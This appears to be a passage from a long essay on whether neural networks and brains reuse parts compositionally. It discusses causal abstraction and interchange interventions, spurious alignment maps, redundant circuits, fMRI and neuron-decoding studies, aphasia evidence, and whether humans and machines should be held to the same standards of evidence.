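Tang and colleagues intervened on a small network to test their account of how it swaps two symbols, but more than one account can pass such tests. The usual standard is causal abstraction, a mapping from a network's states to an algorithm's variables under which interventions on either have matching effects. Since 2025, several groups have found that matches are easier to get than they seem, so a match with an algorithm that handles each part of its input in a separate step may not show that the network does too.

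### Matching a network to an algorithm

Suppose a network sees four shapes and must say whether the first pair and the second pair show the same relation, as in the matching task for animals. An obvious algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then checks whether the two results agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that does this. In a simplified version, each shape x is 0 or 1, and the network has four units:

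u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The network's output is y = |(u₁ + u₂) − (u₃ + u₄)|, where 0 means "yes". Under the proposed mapping, u₁ and u₂ together hold the algorithm's result for the first pair. Both units are 0 if the shapes match, and one is 1 if the shapes differ. u₃ and u₄ do the same for the second pair.

To test the mapping, we run the network on a "base" input, copy in u₁ and u₂ from a run on a "source" input, and let it finish:

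| | u₁, u₂ | u₃, u₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | No |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Base with u₁ and u₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

We then make the same swap in the algorithm. Its first result becomes "different" and its second is already "different", so it also outputs "yes". This is a good test because neither input produces "yes" without the swap.

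Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all such swaps on which the two agree. With N possible inputs,

IIA = (number of base–source pairs with matching answers) / N²

The 16 inputs give 256 pairs, and the answers match on all of them. If we had mapped the first result to u₁ alone, they would match on only 168 pairs (66%), so the measure can reject a wrong mapping.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on a version of this task matched the algorithm only after they rotated its activations, which describes the same state in new coordinates. Researchers call such a change of coordinates an alignment map. It has to be invertible so that they can translate the swapped values back into activations. They usually train the map until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts, so the map itself may be learning the task.

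### Thousands of perfect explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests identify a single explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had 535.8 readings that fitted its activations, or 45,543 in all. In a second search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps. Both algorithms could be mapped onto the network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 such mappings, not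 counting any that was just a narrower version of another.

One circuit can have several readings. In another of their XOR networks, one unit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. The unit computes "not both" if we set a low threshold for counting it as "on", and "neither" if we set a higher one. Each reading is part of a complete account of how the network gets the right answer.

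Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the numbers but still left more than one explanation.

The disagreement is smaller than the counts suggest. XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases on which an explanation could fail. Some of the algorithms are also closely related, such as "at least one but not both" and "not (both or neither)". All of them combine simpler steps, so they all imply that the network has parts and differ only on which ones. Still, anyone who wants to identify those parts faces Quine's problem again, with activations in place of a speaker's behaviour.

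### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must have different activations for different inputs and, for each possible output, some activations that lead to it. The network also needs enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

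Roughly, the proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Since each input produces different activations, the map can identify the input from them and supply the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can choose activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself can carry out the algorithm, so the match is no evidence of how the network computes its answers. Zadrozny's tables made any language compositional in much the same way. Even a network that stored each of Evans's hundred sentences separately would match an algorithm with a rule for each word, provided the network met the proof's assumptions.

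Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia, a family of small language models. A typical prompt is "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Anna". The algorithm they tested for first records whether the giver is the first or second person named, then picks the other one. With flexible maps, which were themselves neural networks, the IIA was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because untrained models can't do the task. But that makes the result more worrying, since these models still passed the test for an algorithm that does it.

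### Simpler maps and further tests

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Later layers of a network multiply and add, so they can easily use information that lies along a single direction. Sutter and colleagues' results give some support for this restriction. As one Pythia model trained, simpler maps became good enough for a near-perfect match, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did, so they may have supplied some of the ability. The restriction could also hide real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size, and a rotation can't separate the two.

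Simple maps can also mislead. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations matter. The first is −3 after "the man" and 3 after "the woman", and doesn't affect the verb. The second makes the next verb "is" if it is negative and "are" if it is positive, and it is −1 after both phrases because both are singular. Now suppose the map's new coordinate runs diagonally between these two. Copying that coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" adds 3 to both numbers, which changes (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the model writes "are". It looks as though the model makes verbs plural for women, but this happens only because the map combines two unrelated directions.

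Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found linear maps, only slightly more flexible than rotations, that do this in real models. Llama3.1-8b, for example, gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right, and they looked in it for a variable that records whether to carry a ten. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should give 81. They found a map for which such swaps usually worked. But when they removed the two dimensions the map relied on, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right. Models can sometimes make up for a missing component, so this result isn't conclusive, but it agrees with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that a closely related model adds without carrying.

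This case shows why a swap needs an ablation alongside it. A successful swap shows that researchers can control the answer by changing some part of the activations, but not that the network normally uses that part to produce the answer.

Another check is to try the map on new inputs. The maps trained on Pythia failed when the test sentences contained names missing from the maps' training set. This was in effect Evans's new-word test applied to the map. Geiger and colleagues also think that looking at generalisation and prediction is the best way to investigate which maps to allow. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes wider calls for claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable and reproducible.

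We could also accept several explanations at once. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets engineers predict and control a network, they may not care whether it is the only one. For our question, accepting several explanations is harmless if they all involve reused parts, but not if one does and another doesn't.

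### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

A language model can also have more than one circuit for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an early language model, for circuits that overlapped as little as possible. For prompts like the one about Anna and Ben, they found two circuits that each produced the right answer every time with all other connections switched off. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single circuit is *the* mechanism for the task, and that many partly redundant routes contribute to it.

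They are right that a circuit found this way is not *the* mechanism, but the circuits may not be separate mechanisms either. Switching off about 96% of the connections puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, and the search finds whatever works in that state. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, although nearly all of the second circuit was still in place, so the second is not a spare copy of the first. Either the 96 connections they share are disproportionately important, or what a circuit does depends on what else is running in the model.

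In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits do the same thing. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model repeats part of a sequence of words. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches with equally common words. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers' methods did detect a difference in small networks they had trained to follow two rules that used different components. The differences between the Pythia circuits in this case therefore probably come from noise in the search, not from separate mechanisms.

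Other results also suggest that a list of components is a poor way to identify a mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks learned to track perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. The smallest group of units carrying this information had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. The networks may all use the same variable but store it differently. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons in larger language models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. Two ways of disabling the same neurons also led to completely different conclusions about them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore compares circuits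 through more abstract descriptions of what they represent.

### Parts that are spread out or approximate

In the toy network, two units hold the result of comparing the first pair of shapes. In a trained network, the same result might be a direction across hundreds of units, all of which also help represent other things. That direction can still be a part in the relevant sense if researchers can change it separately and predict the effect.

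Approximate matches are harder to interpret. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the two-step algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same. A second algorithm, with this exception written into it, matches the network perfectly. So to say that the network misrepresents the pair, which is the natural description, we have to prefer the less accurate algorithm, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct such answers. This applies the distinction between competence and performance to a network's inner states, where it is just as easy to abuse.

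If a match can be approximate, being compositional is a matter of degree in at least two ways. First, only some of the behaviour may depend on shared parts. The speaker who used rules for only five of Evans's ten names was compositional for half the language. Second, a part's effect may depend to some extent on what it combines with. The word roles in Llama3-70B were not fully separate from the words that filled them. A single score can't distinguish these. An IIA of 90% could mean that a network uses the algorithm for most inputs and something else for the rest, or that it uses a close approximation of the algorithm for all of them.

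Systems can also have more or less machinery for combining the parts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained Transformers to write steps of simple proofs. Some proofs needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Others put one rule inside another, as in proving "(p and q) or r". They identified "bridge" components, which were in the circuit for a nested proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. In networks with many weights fixed at zero, disabling these components lowered accuracy on nested proofs but had little effect on the single rules. This resembles the imagined patient who still knows "a" and "F" but can't understand "Fa", and it is evidence that the network has something extra for combining rules. That evidence depends on how they extracted the circuits. In the same study, whether two networks seemed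 to share most of their attention heads depended on how Sheng and Fu broke ties between heads with equal scores.

### How much of the problem returns

Inspecting the mechanism runs into much of the same problem as testing behaviour, because any finite set of interventions fits more than one explanation. If we put no limits on how an explanation's variables map onto a network's internal states, looking inside the network rules out almost no explanation. We have to decide in advance how a network could plausibly encode a variable, just as we had to limit the operations for combining numerals.

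But researchers who can intervene are still better off than those who can only observe. If Evans's two speakers were networks, researchers could tell them apart by disabling a single state. Further tests, such as ablations and new names, also cast doubt on the false explanations described above. The remaining disagreements are more often about which parts a network has or where they are than about whether it reuses any.

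These tests are practical because researchers can run a network repeatedly from the same state and copy activations exactly from one run to another, which nobody can do with a living brain.

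## Evidence from human and animal brains

Researchers rely mostly on decoding to study how a living brain combines parts. They record brain activity and train a program, called a decoder or classifier, to identify from the recordings what the person or animal was reading or seeing. As with probes of networks, a decoder's success doesn't show that the brain uses the information. Studying what happens when the brain is changed gives better evidence of use, and in people the change is usually an injury.

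### Who did what to whom

In 2015 the cognitive scientists Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene looked for the brain activity that distinguishes sentences like "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. A decoder could use activity in the left mid-superior temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, to tell such sentences apart. Since the two sentences contain the same words, the difference had to come from how the words combine.

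A second experiment, described in *A representational asymmetry for composition in the human left-middle temporal gyrus* (Frankland and Greene, 2019), tested the roles separately. Twenty-five people read sentences made from four nouns ("dog", "cat", "girl" and "man") and five verbs, such as "chased" and "scratched". Combining every pair of different nouns with every verb gives 60 events, and everyone read about each event six times. The decoder was trained on sentences with only some of the verbs to recognise who was acting, such as the man. It was then tested on identifying the actor in sentences with a verb left out of its training.

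Guessing among four nouns would be right 25% of the time. The decoder beat chance for the actor in one part of the region and for the one acted on in another part. (Beating chance is a low bar here, since a decoder with an accuracy of 30% would pass it and still be wrong most of the time.)

The success with new verbs matters most, because it suggests that the brain uses a similar pattern for the man whether he is chasing or scratching. Word order doesn't explain this success, because the sentences were randomly active or passive, so the actor was sometimes the first noun and sometimes the second. Order does matter in other parts of the brain. *Decoding words during sentence production* describes recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface while people spoke. In the area that controls speech movements, the nouns of a passive sentence appeared in the order in which people said them.

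However, this kind of decoding can't show how a word is connected to its role. *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* reproduces the 2015 results in a simulation where one group of neurons stands for "truck" whatever its role, and neurons elsewhere link that group to a role. But a brain could also have one pattern for the truck as actor and an unrelated one for the truck as the thing acted on. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this kind of scheme, using the example of "John-as-lover" and "John-as-loved". The decoder learned each role separately, so its success fits both accounts.

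Linguists also criticised the study. *Brains, grammars and hype (part 1)* (2015) complains that researchers in this field treat behavioural evidence, however good, as unable to reveal much. *Brains, grammars and hype (part 2)* (2015) accepts that finding a region sensitive to these roles would be useful, but objects that the study claims a lot more. The first complaint has some force, because people's ability to say who hit whom already shows that their brains register the difference somewhere. The scans add a location and some evidence that the patterns recur across verbs.

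### Later tests of the sentence results

Frankland and Greene reanalysed the 2015 data using a separate decoder for each verb. From activity in a nearby region, the middle temporal gyrus, the decoders could identify who was chased but not who did the chasing. This matches a common view in linguistics that a verb first combines with its object, and the resulting phrase then combines with the subject.

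A further experiment supported this idea more weakly. One model combined verb-specific patterns for the one acted on with general patterns for the actor. It predicted brain activity for new sentences, and a model with the two roles swapped did not. But the difference between the two models was not significant (p = 0.21). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

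Frankland and Greene (2020) report the main results of this experiment in *Two Ways to Build a Thought*. They analysed scans of 48 people reading 240 sentences once each, such as "the moose chased the cow". None of the sentences turned up in a Google search, so the participants had probably never read them. The researchers fitted their models to 200 of the sentences, then used the models to predict brain activity for the other 40. This tests compositional generalisation using brain activity instead of answers.

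Three regions gave different results:

- The temporal region from the 2015 study reused broad roles, such as the woman as actor, across verbs.
- A region at the front of the brain, in the medial prefrontal cortex, reused narrower combinations, such as the woman as chaser.
- Part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, did nearly the opposite. Its activity was especially dissimilar for sentences that shared one of these narrower combinations, which may help to keep similar memories apart.

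So a single brain seems to have some activity patterns that recur across sentences and others that keep similar sentences distinct. Decoding alone can't show which of them a person relies on to understand a sentence.

The same two researchers produced these later results, and they had already used part of the second dataset in 2015 to replicate the original finding. In *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, Shain, Kean and colleagues scanned individuals in detail and found that areas throughout the brain's language network respond to both grammar and meaning, contrary to earlier claims that these have separate regions. This is a reason for caution about assigning each job to its own region, but it doesn't directly contradict the 2015 result, because they weren't studying actors and those acted on.

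### Building shapes from blocks

The best test of an additive code in the human brain uses a block-building task rather than language. In *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit*, Schwartenbeck, Baram and colleagues (2023) taught 30 people to build silhouettes by placing blocks on top of or beside one another. The nine blocks could be connected in at least six trillion ways. After two days of training, the participants worked out how to build silhouettes they had never seen while lying in an fMRI scanner.

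Let W/X stand for block W on top of block X. If the brain represents a silhouette by adding a pattern for the top block to a pattern for the bottom block, then the patterns should obey

W/X − Y/X + Y/Z = W/Z

The two patterns for X at the bottom cancel, and so do the two for Y at the top, leaving W at the top and Z at the bottom. Schwartenbeck and colleagues tested whether the result was more like the activity for W above Z than the activity for Z above W, which contains the same two blocks. There would be no difference if the brain registered only which blocks were present, or if it gave every silhouette its own unrelated pattern.

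For silhouettes made from two basic blocks, the prediction held in the medial prefrontal cortex (p = 0.022) and the front of the hippocampus (p = 0.028). There was no significant effect for silhouettes made from larger, ready-made chunks alone. The p-values are not very small, so a replication would be useful. Still, this is more informative than ordinary decoding because it tests a prediction about how the patterns for different wholes should be related.

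The equation holds even if W at the top has nothing in common with W at the bottom, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection could apply here too. But another analysis of the same scans partly addresses it. Brain activity tends to weaken when something repeats, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex weakened more when successive silhouettes shared blocks, regardless of the blocks' positions. This suggests that the region also represents blocks independently of their position.

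Schwartenbeck and colleagues then used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to study the timing in 20 other people. MEG measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce and tracks brain activity much faster than fMRI. This task had only four blocks, and one of them was in every silhouette. The researchers looked for replay, in which the brain rapidly reactivates several items in sequence. Early in each trial, sequences ran from all the other blocks, including the one that was not in the silhouette, to the block that was always present. From about 1.6 seconds onwards, only sequences from a block connected to it remained.

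The researchers interpret these sequences as guesses that the brain tests and narrows down. That fits the order of events, but the participants might instead have been shifting their attention from block to block, which would produce the sequences as a by-product. The researchers call replay a "candidate mechanism" and found no significant replay when they later asked participants about the relation between two blocks. They also declined to interpret one early effect, because participants could predict the block that was always present before the silhouette appeared.

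Some later work makes a causal role for replay more plausible. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* proposes that hippocampal cells store combinations of simpler elements, such as a place and its direction and distance from a landmark. In recordings, cells began firing in new places after replay that started from a newly discovered landmark. When the landmark moved, a new firing location appeared at the same distance and direction from its new position. The proposal therefore makes specific predictions about individual cells, but the evidence that replay causes these changes is still limited to the order of events.

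*Memory reactivation during rest forms shortcuts in a cognitive map* comes closer to an intervention, because the researchers used sounds to reactivate memories. The shortcuts in the title are direct links between things that had been connected only through a third. But a sound can affect much more in the brain than replay, and replay is again only a candidate explanation.

### Monkeys that reuse neural patterns

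Researchers can record from individual neurons in animals. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two macaques on three tasks. In each task, a coloured shape appeared on a screen and the monkey had to look towards one of four corners. The shapes ranged from a "bunny" to a "tee", and the colours from red to green.

| Task | What to judge | Where to look |
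|---|---|---|
| Shape task | Shape | Bunny: upper left. Tee: lower right |
| Mixed task | Colour | Green: upper left. Red: lower right |
| Colour task | Colour | Green: lower left. Red: upper right |

The mixed task combines the judgement from the colour task with the eye movements from the shape task. The monkeys had to work out from their rewards which task they were doing. They got between 77% and 92% of trials right, depending on the monkey and the task.

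The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain regions. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained to tell red from green in the colour task could also do so in the mixed task, and vice versa. Decoders for eye movements also transferred in both directions between the shape task and the mixed task. On individual trials, the strength of the shared colour pattern predicted the strength of the shared movement pattern shortly afterwards. After a switch from the shape task to the mixed task, the colour pattern became easier to decode as the monkeys worked out which task they were doing, with accuracy rising from 64% to 69%.

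In both colour tasks, red meant looking right and green meant looking left, so a decoder that seemed to detect colour could have been detecting the horizontal direction of the planned movement. The timing makes this unlikely, since the shared colour information appeared 65 milliseconds after the stimulus and the shared movement information appeared 63 milliseconds later. Tafazoli and colleagues also ran separate controls for movement.

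The patterns can't match only because red looks the same in every task. The colour decoder transferred less well in three of the other regions and not significantly in the fourth, even though colour was decodable there within a task, so reuse was not inevitable.

The more serious limit is that the monkeys had practised all three tasks for months. They never faced a new combination, so the study doesn't show that having the parts allowed them to do the mixed task. They could have learned it from scratch and developed patterns shared with the other tasks along the way. The researchers leave the question of whether shared patterns help animals learn new tasks to future work.

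The review *Cognitive Control* describes experiments in which people correctly followed new combinations of familiar rules on the first attempt. Decoders trained on fMRI activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex transferred between familiar and new combinations, and later work linked the strength of the activity patterns to performance. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* found that performance on a task that involved remembering tones was better when medial prefrontal patterns from different stages of the task overlapped more. Both links are correlations, so a factor such as alertness could improve both the patterns and performance.

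Tafazoli and colleagues recorded neurons but did not alter them. An intervention could test directly whether the monkey's brain uses the shared colour pattern in both tasks. If it does, pushing the pattern from green towards red should send the monkey's eyes to the lower right in the mixed task and to the upper right in the colour task. This intervention would be the equivalent of activation swapping in a network.

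### What brain damage takes away

Injuries alter the brain, but researchers can't choose where. Evans expected someone who could no longer understand a word to stop understanding every sentence containing it. Most of the relevant research on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, concerns a different component, the ability to work out who did what to whom.

Researchers test this with reversible sentences, such as "The girl chased the dog", which still make sense when the two nouns are swapped. "The girl ate the apple" is not reversible, so someone who knows the words can guess who ate what without using the grammar. A patient who understands sentences like this but confuses who chased whom in reversible ones seems to have kept the words and lost a way of combining them. Such a patient resembles the imagined one who still understands "a" and "F" but not "Fa".

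The damage behind such problems tends to lie roughly where the imaging studies would suggest. *The Neurofunctional Correlates of Morphosyntactic and Thematic Impairments in Aphasia*, a systematic review, found that 19 of 25 experiments linked role assignment to the superior temporal gyrus, which includes part of Frankland and Greene's region. Frankland and Greene also cite an earlier study in which damage to that region impaired the ability to assign roles. This is the best available evidence that the region contributes to understanding roles and does not merely contain information about them.

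The experiments differ on the location, however. Most that specify a part of the gyrus implicate the back, but some implicate the front. The angular gyrus, further back in the brain, was involved in 44% of the experiments. A stroke can also destroy neighbouring regions that do different jobs, so abilities that are lost together need not depend on the same region, as with the list speaker whose entries lay side by side.

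Reversible sentences are also harder to remember and process than many others. *Distinct neural correlates of morphosyntactic and thematic comprehension processes in aphasia* notes that some researchers attribute the role of these regions to short-term memory. In some studies, however, controlling for patients' memory for speech sounds made little difference to which areas mattered. The same paper describes an experiment in which magnetic pulses aimed at part of the left parietal lobe disrupted healthy people's understanding of reversible passive sentences but not of other sentences. This is stronger causal evidence than an injury provides, because the researchers chose the site. But if the site were needed to assign roles in general, the pulses should have disrupted understanding of active sentences too. The site may instead help with unusual word orders, or with difficult sentences of any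 kind.

These studies compare types of sentence, so they can't test Evans's prediction about individual words, for example that a patient who loses "dog" also loses every sentence about dogs. But they suggest that brain damage can impair the ability to combine words more than it impairs vocabulary, which is hard to explain if people store each sentence whole.

These injuries also do not show whether the actor and the one acted on have separate areas, as the 2015 scans suggest. The two areas are so close that a stroke could easily damage both. Even an injury to only one of them might go unnoticed, because a patient who knew that the dog was chased and that the only other character was the girl could work out that the girl chased it.

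### How much of a brain researchers can reach

Tang and colleagues could read and change any number in their network. In Frankland and Greene's 2015 study, each small region measured contained roughly a million neurons, according to Yale Scientific. Two groups of neurons with different functions in the same region would show up as a single signal. The macaque study could distinguish individual neurons, but it recorded only 1,081, a tiny fraction of the billions in a monkey's brain, and the researchers had to pool neurons from different recording sessions for decoding.

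Repeating a trial is also less useful with a brain than with an artificial network, which researchers can rerun from exactly the same state. A person reading a sentence for the sixth time remembers it, gets bored or thinks about something else. Researchers therefore average over many trials and people, which can hide differences in how individuals do the task.

Altering a brain is harder still. In people, magnetic pulses affect a huge number of neurons at once, while surgery and strokes destroy tissue permanently. Animal researchers can silence or stimulate much smaller groups of neurons, but they can't set each neuron's activity to what it was on another trial. So no human or animal result is as complete as Exoo and colleagues' evidence about their small network.

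## Whether one standard can serve humans, animals and machines

Nobody has yet shown that people are compositional by the standard that Exoo and colleagues met with a small network. Most cognitive scientists accept that people are compositional, mainly because of what people say and understand. When a language model does similar things, many researchers ask to see the mechanism. This could be a double standard, or it could reflect differences in what researchers know about people and machines.

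### The case for equal standards

Griffiths and colleagues want the same standard for humans and machines. The traditional case for symbols in the human mind relied on behaviour. People recombine familiar ideas, produce sentences they have never heard, and learn rules from a few examples. Neural networks now do these things too. In one study that Griffiths and colleagues cite, about 67% of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Mistakes could also produce new structures ("the dog are barking" probably has one), but language models' new sentences are generally grammatical.

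Because networks produce the same behaviour, Griffiths and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to explain human thinking by symbols must now find new kinds of evidence or show that successful networks implement symbol systems. They don't claim that networks match people. A change of spelling or tone, for example, can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request. But people are inconsistent too, and knowledge of the world interferes with both people's and models' judgements of whether an argument is logically valid.

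This argument is persuasive about symbols, but it is a weaker objection to inferring reused parts from behaviour. A network without built-in symbols can still learn to reuse parts, as Exoo and colleagues' network did. If most networks that passed a demanding test turned out to reuse parts, passing it would still be good evidence that people do too.

Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, warns against inferring that people think like language models from the fact that the models talk like people, because similar output doesn't imply a similar architecture. Griffiths and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they suggest that networks increasingly explain how human brains approximate symbol systems. But they present this as a hypothesis and want to test it by comparing errors, reaction times and what each system can put into words, as well as accuracy.

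### Three cases, and a stricter protocol

Vegner and colleagues ask for more than matching behaviour. What a result shows depends, on their account, on whether the test is valid, meaning that only the ability in question could produce a pass. They distinguish three cases:

| Is the test valid? | Does the system pass? | What follows about its representations |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Nothing |
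| Yes | Yes | Evidence that they are systematic, but proof requires inspecting them |
| Yes | No | They may be unsystematic, or the system may be unable to use them |

The last case covers both a distracted child and a network like that of Kobayashi and colleagues, which encoded the right parts but did not use them.

If a test were valid in this strict sense, passing it would be proof, but researchers can rarely be sure that a test is valid, even a test for people. The scheme would put people's success with new sentences in the middle row at best, as evidence that falls short of proof.

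In *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, Cao and Wang (2026) turn this division into rules for reaching a verdict. They trained T5 models to convert sentences into logical notation, using sets of seven sentences in which one thing changes at a time, such as who is acting. They then checked whether they could read the roles from the model's activations, and whether swapping, removing or restoring that information changed the output more than comparable interventions did. The possible verdicts are "unsupported", "present-only" (the information is there, but with too little evidence that the model uses it), "causal-use" and "undetermined". The verdict on the explanation that T5 keeps track of who fills which role was "causal-use".

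Behaviour can contribute at most 4% of the weight in these decisions. The protocol's strictness reduced false reports of use in 41 test cases where Cao and Wang already knew whether the model used the information. The model did not use it in 34 of these cases, and the full protocol wrongly reported use in one of them. Treating any readable information as used would have produced 13 such mistakes.

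Under these rules, Frankland and Greene's brain scans alone could justify a rating of "present-only" at most. That is not a flaw in a protocol for networks, but if the protocol became the general standard, human compositionality would remain unproven for as long as researchers lack the tools to intervene precisely on a living brain.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also treats good output as only one part of the evidence for a human-like ability. It proposes building systems that plainly lack the ability but get the same scores. This is a useful way to check a test, and researchers could also apply it to tests for people and animals.

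### Inferring a language of thought from behaviour

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, are much more willing to infer inner structure from behaviour, at least in people and animals. They list six properties typical of a language of thought:

- It has separate parts, so a mind can lose one and keep the others.
- A part stays the same whatever role it plays.
- Some parts describe others, as "tall" describes Mary in "Mary is tall".
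- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- Its representations feed automatically into reasoning.
- Its contents can be abstract, such as "bottle" without any particular shape or colour.

The argument is that the properties tend to occur together, though no single one is essential. A language of thought predicts this pattern, which would otherwise be surprising. For instance, people remembering several objects can forget an object's colour but keep its orientation, and they sometimes attach one object's feature to another. These errors suggest that the memory has separate parts that can change places, and they are hard to explain if memory stores something like a photograph.

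In one test given to animals, an experimenter hides one treat in each of two pairs of cups and then reveals that one cup is empty, so the other cup in that pair must contain a treat. An animal that avoided the empty cup and guessed among the other three would choose that cup a third of the time. An African grey parrot called Griffin chose it on nearly every trial and did better than five-year-old children.

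This result rules out a simple strategy without anyone examining the parrot's brain, but it doesn't establish that the parrot has symbols for "or" and "not". The psychologist Susan Carey has suggested that baboons and young children imagine one possible arrangement at a time, which would explain why they choose correctly only about half the time. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that imagining one arrangement at a time would not produce a score as high as Griffin's. They seem right, though other explanations without logical symbols may remain.

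They are stricter about networks. They say a network can perform well on a few tasks without having human-like competence. They cite image classifiers that called a circle with a jagged outline a square, apparently because the classifiers relied on local edges rather than overall shape. In a commentary printed with the article, the philosopher David Pereplyotchik objects that they count a network's poor performance against its competence while insisting elsewhere that performance is a poor guide to competence.

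He has a point, but their explanations for children's failures yield predictions. Ten-month-old infants often fail to expect two objects behind a screen after seeing a duck and a ball emerge one at a time. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the infants have the information they need but fail to use it. Consistent with this, four-month-olds succeeded on a similar task after an experimenter had shown them what each object was for. A fair test of a network would also include a search for conditions under which it succeeds.

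Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that even human thinking poorly fits the language-of-thought hypothesis's predictions about separate parts, stable roles and logical operators. Anyone who uses human performance as the standard therefore has to say which account of it they mean.

### Bias against machines

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways of judging models unfairly, one of which is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of the ability. In one experiment it discusses, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with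 deeper nesting than the people had faced.

The other bias, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's method because people do the task differently. If a network learned a general procedure for addition, it would be able to add even if no human used that procedure. A table of memorised sums would not be enough, because Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how general and flexible it is.

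Requiring a network to use the same parts as people would be chauvinism in this sense, but asking whether it reuses parts is not, because compositional processing requires reused parts in any system. Llama3-8B doesn't follow the column method when it does arithmetic, but that alone is no reason to deny that it adds. It is better to ask how far its collection of partial rules extends to new sums.

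Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but not that every human feature is a requirement. So even if people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, they need not be the only possible standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that researchers sometimes expect near-perfect scores from a network while ignoring people's mistakes, which compares the network with an idealised human. Researchers should either make allowances for both or count both sets of errors under matched conditions.

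### Why the same score can support different conclusions

There is a good defence of treating people and machines differently. A pass is strong evidence of compositionality only if a system without it would probably fail, and that depends on what else the system could be doing. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If C means that the system is compositional,

P(C | pass) = P(pass | C) × P(C) / [P(pass | C) × P(C) + P(pass | not C) × P(not C)]

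Suppose that P(C) is 0.5 before the test and that a compositional system would pass 90% of the time. The table compares a system that has few other ways to pass with one that has many. The inputs are invented for illustration.

| | Few other ways to pass | Many other ways to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if not compositional | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Probability of C after a pass | 0.95 | 0.6 |
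| Probability of C after a failure | 0.10 | 0.2 |

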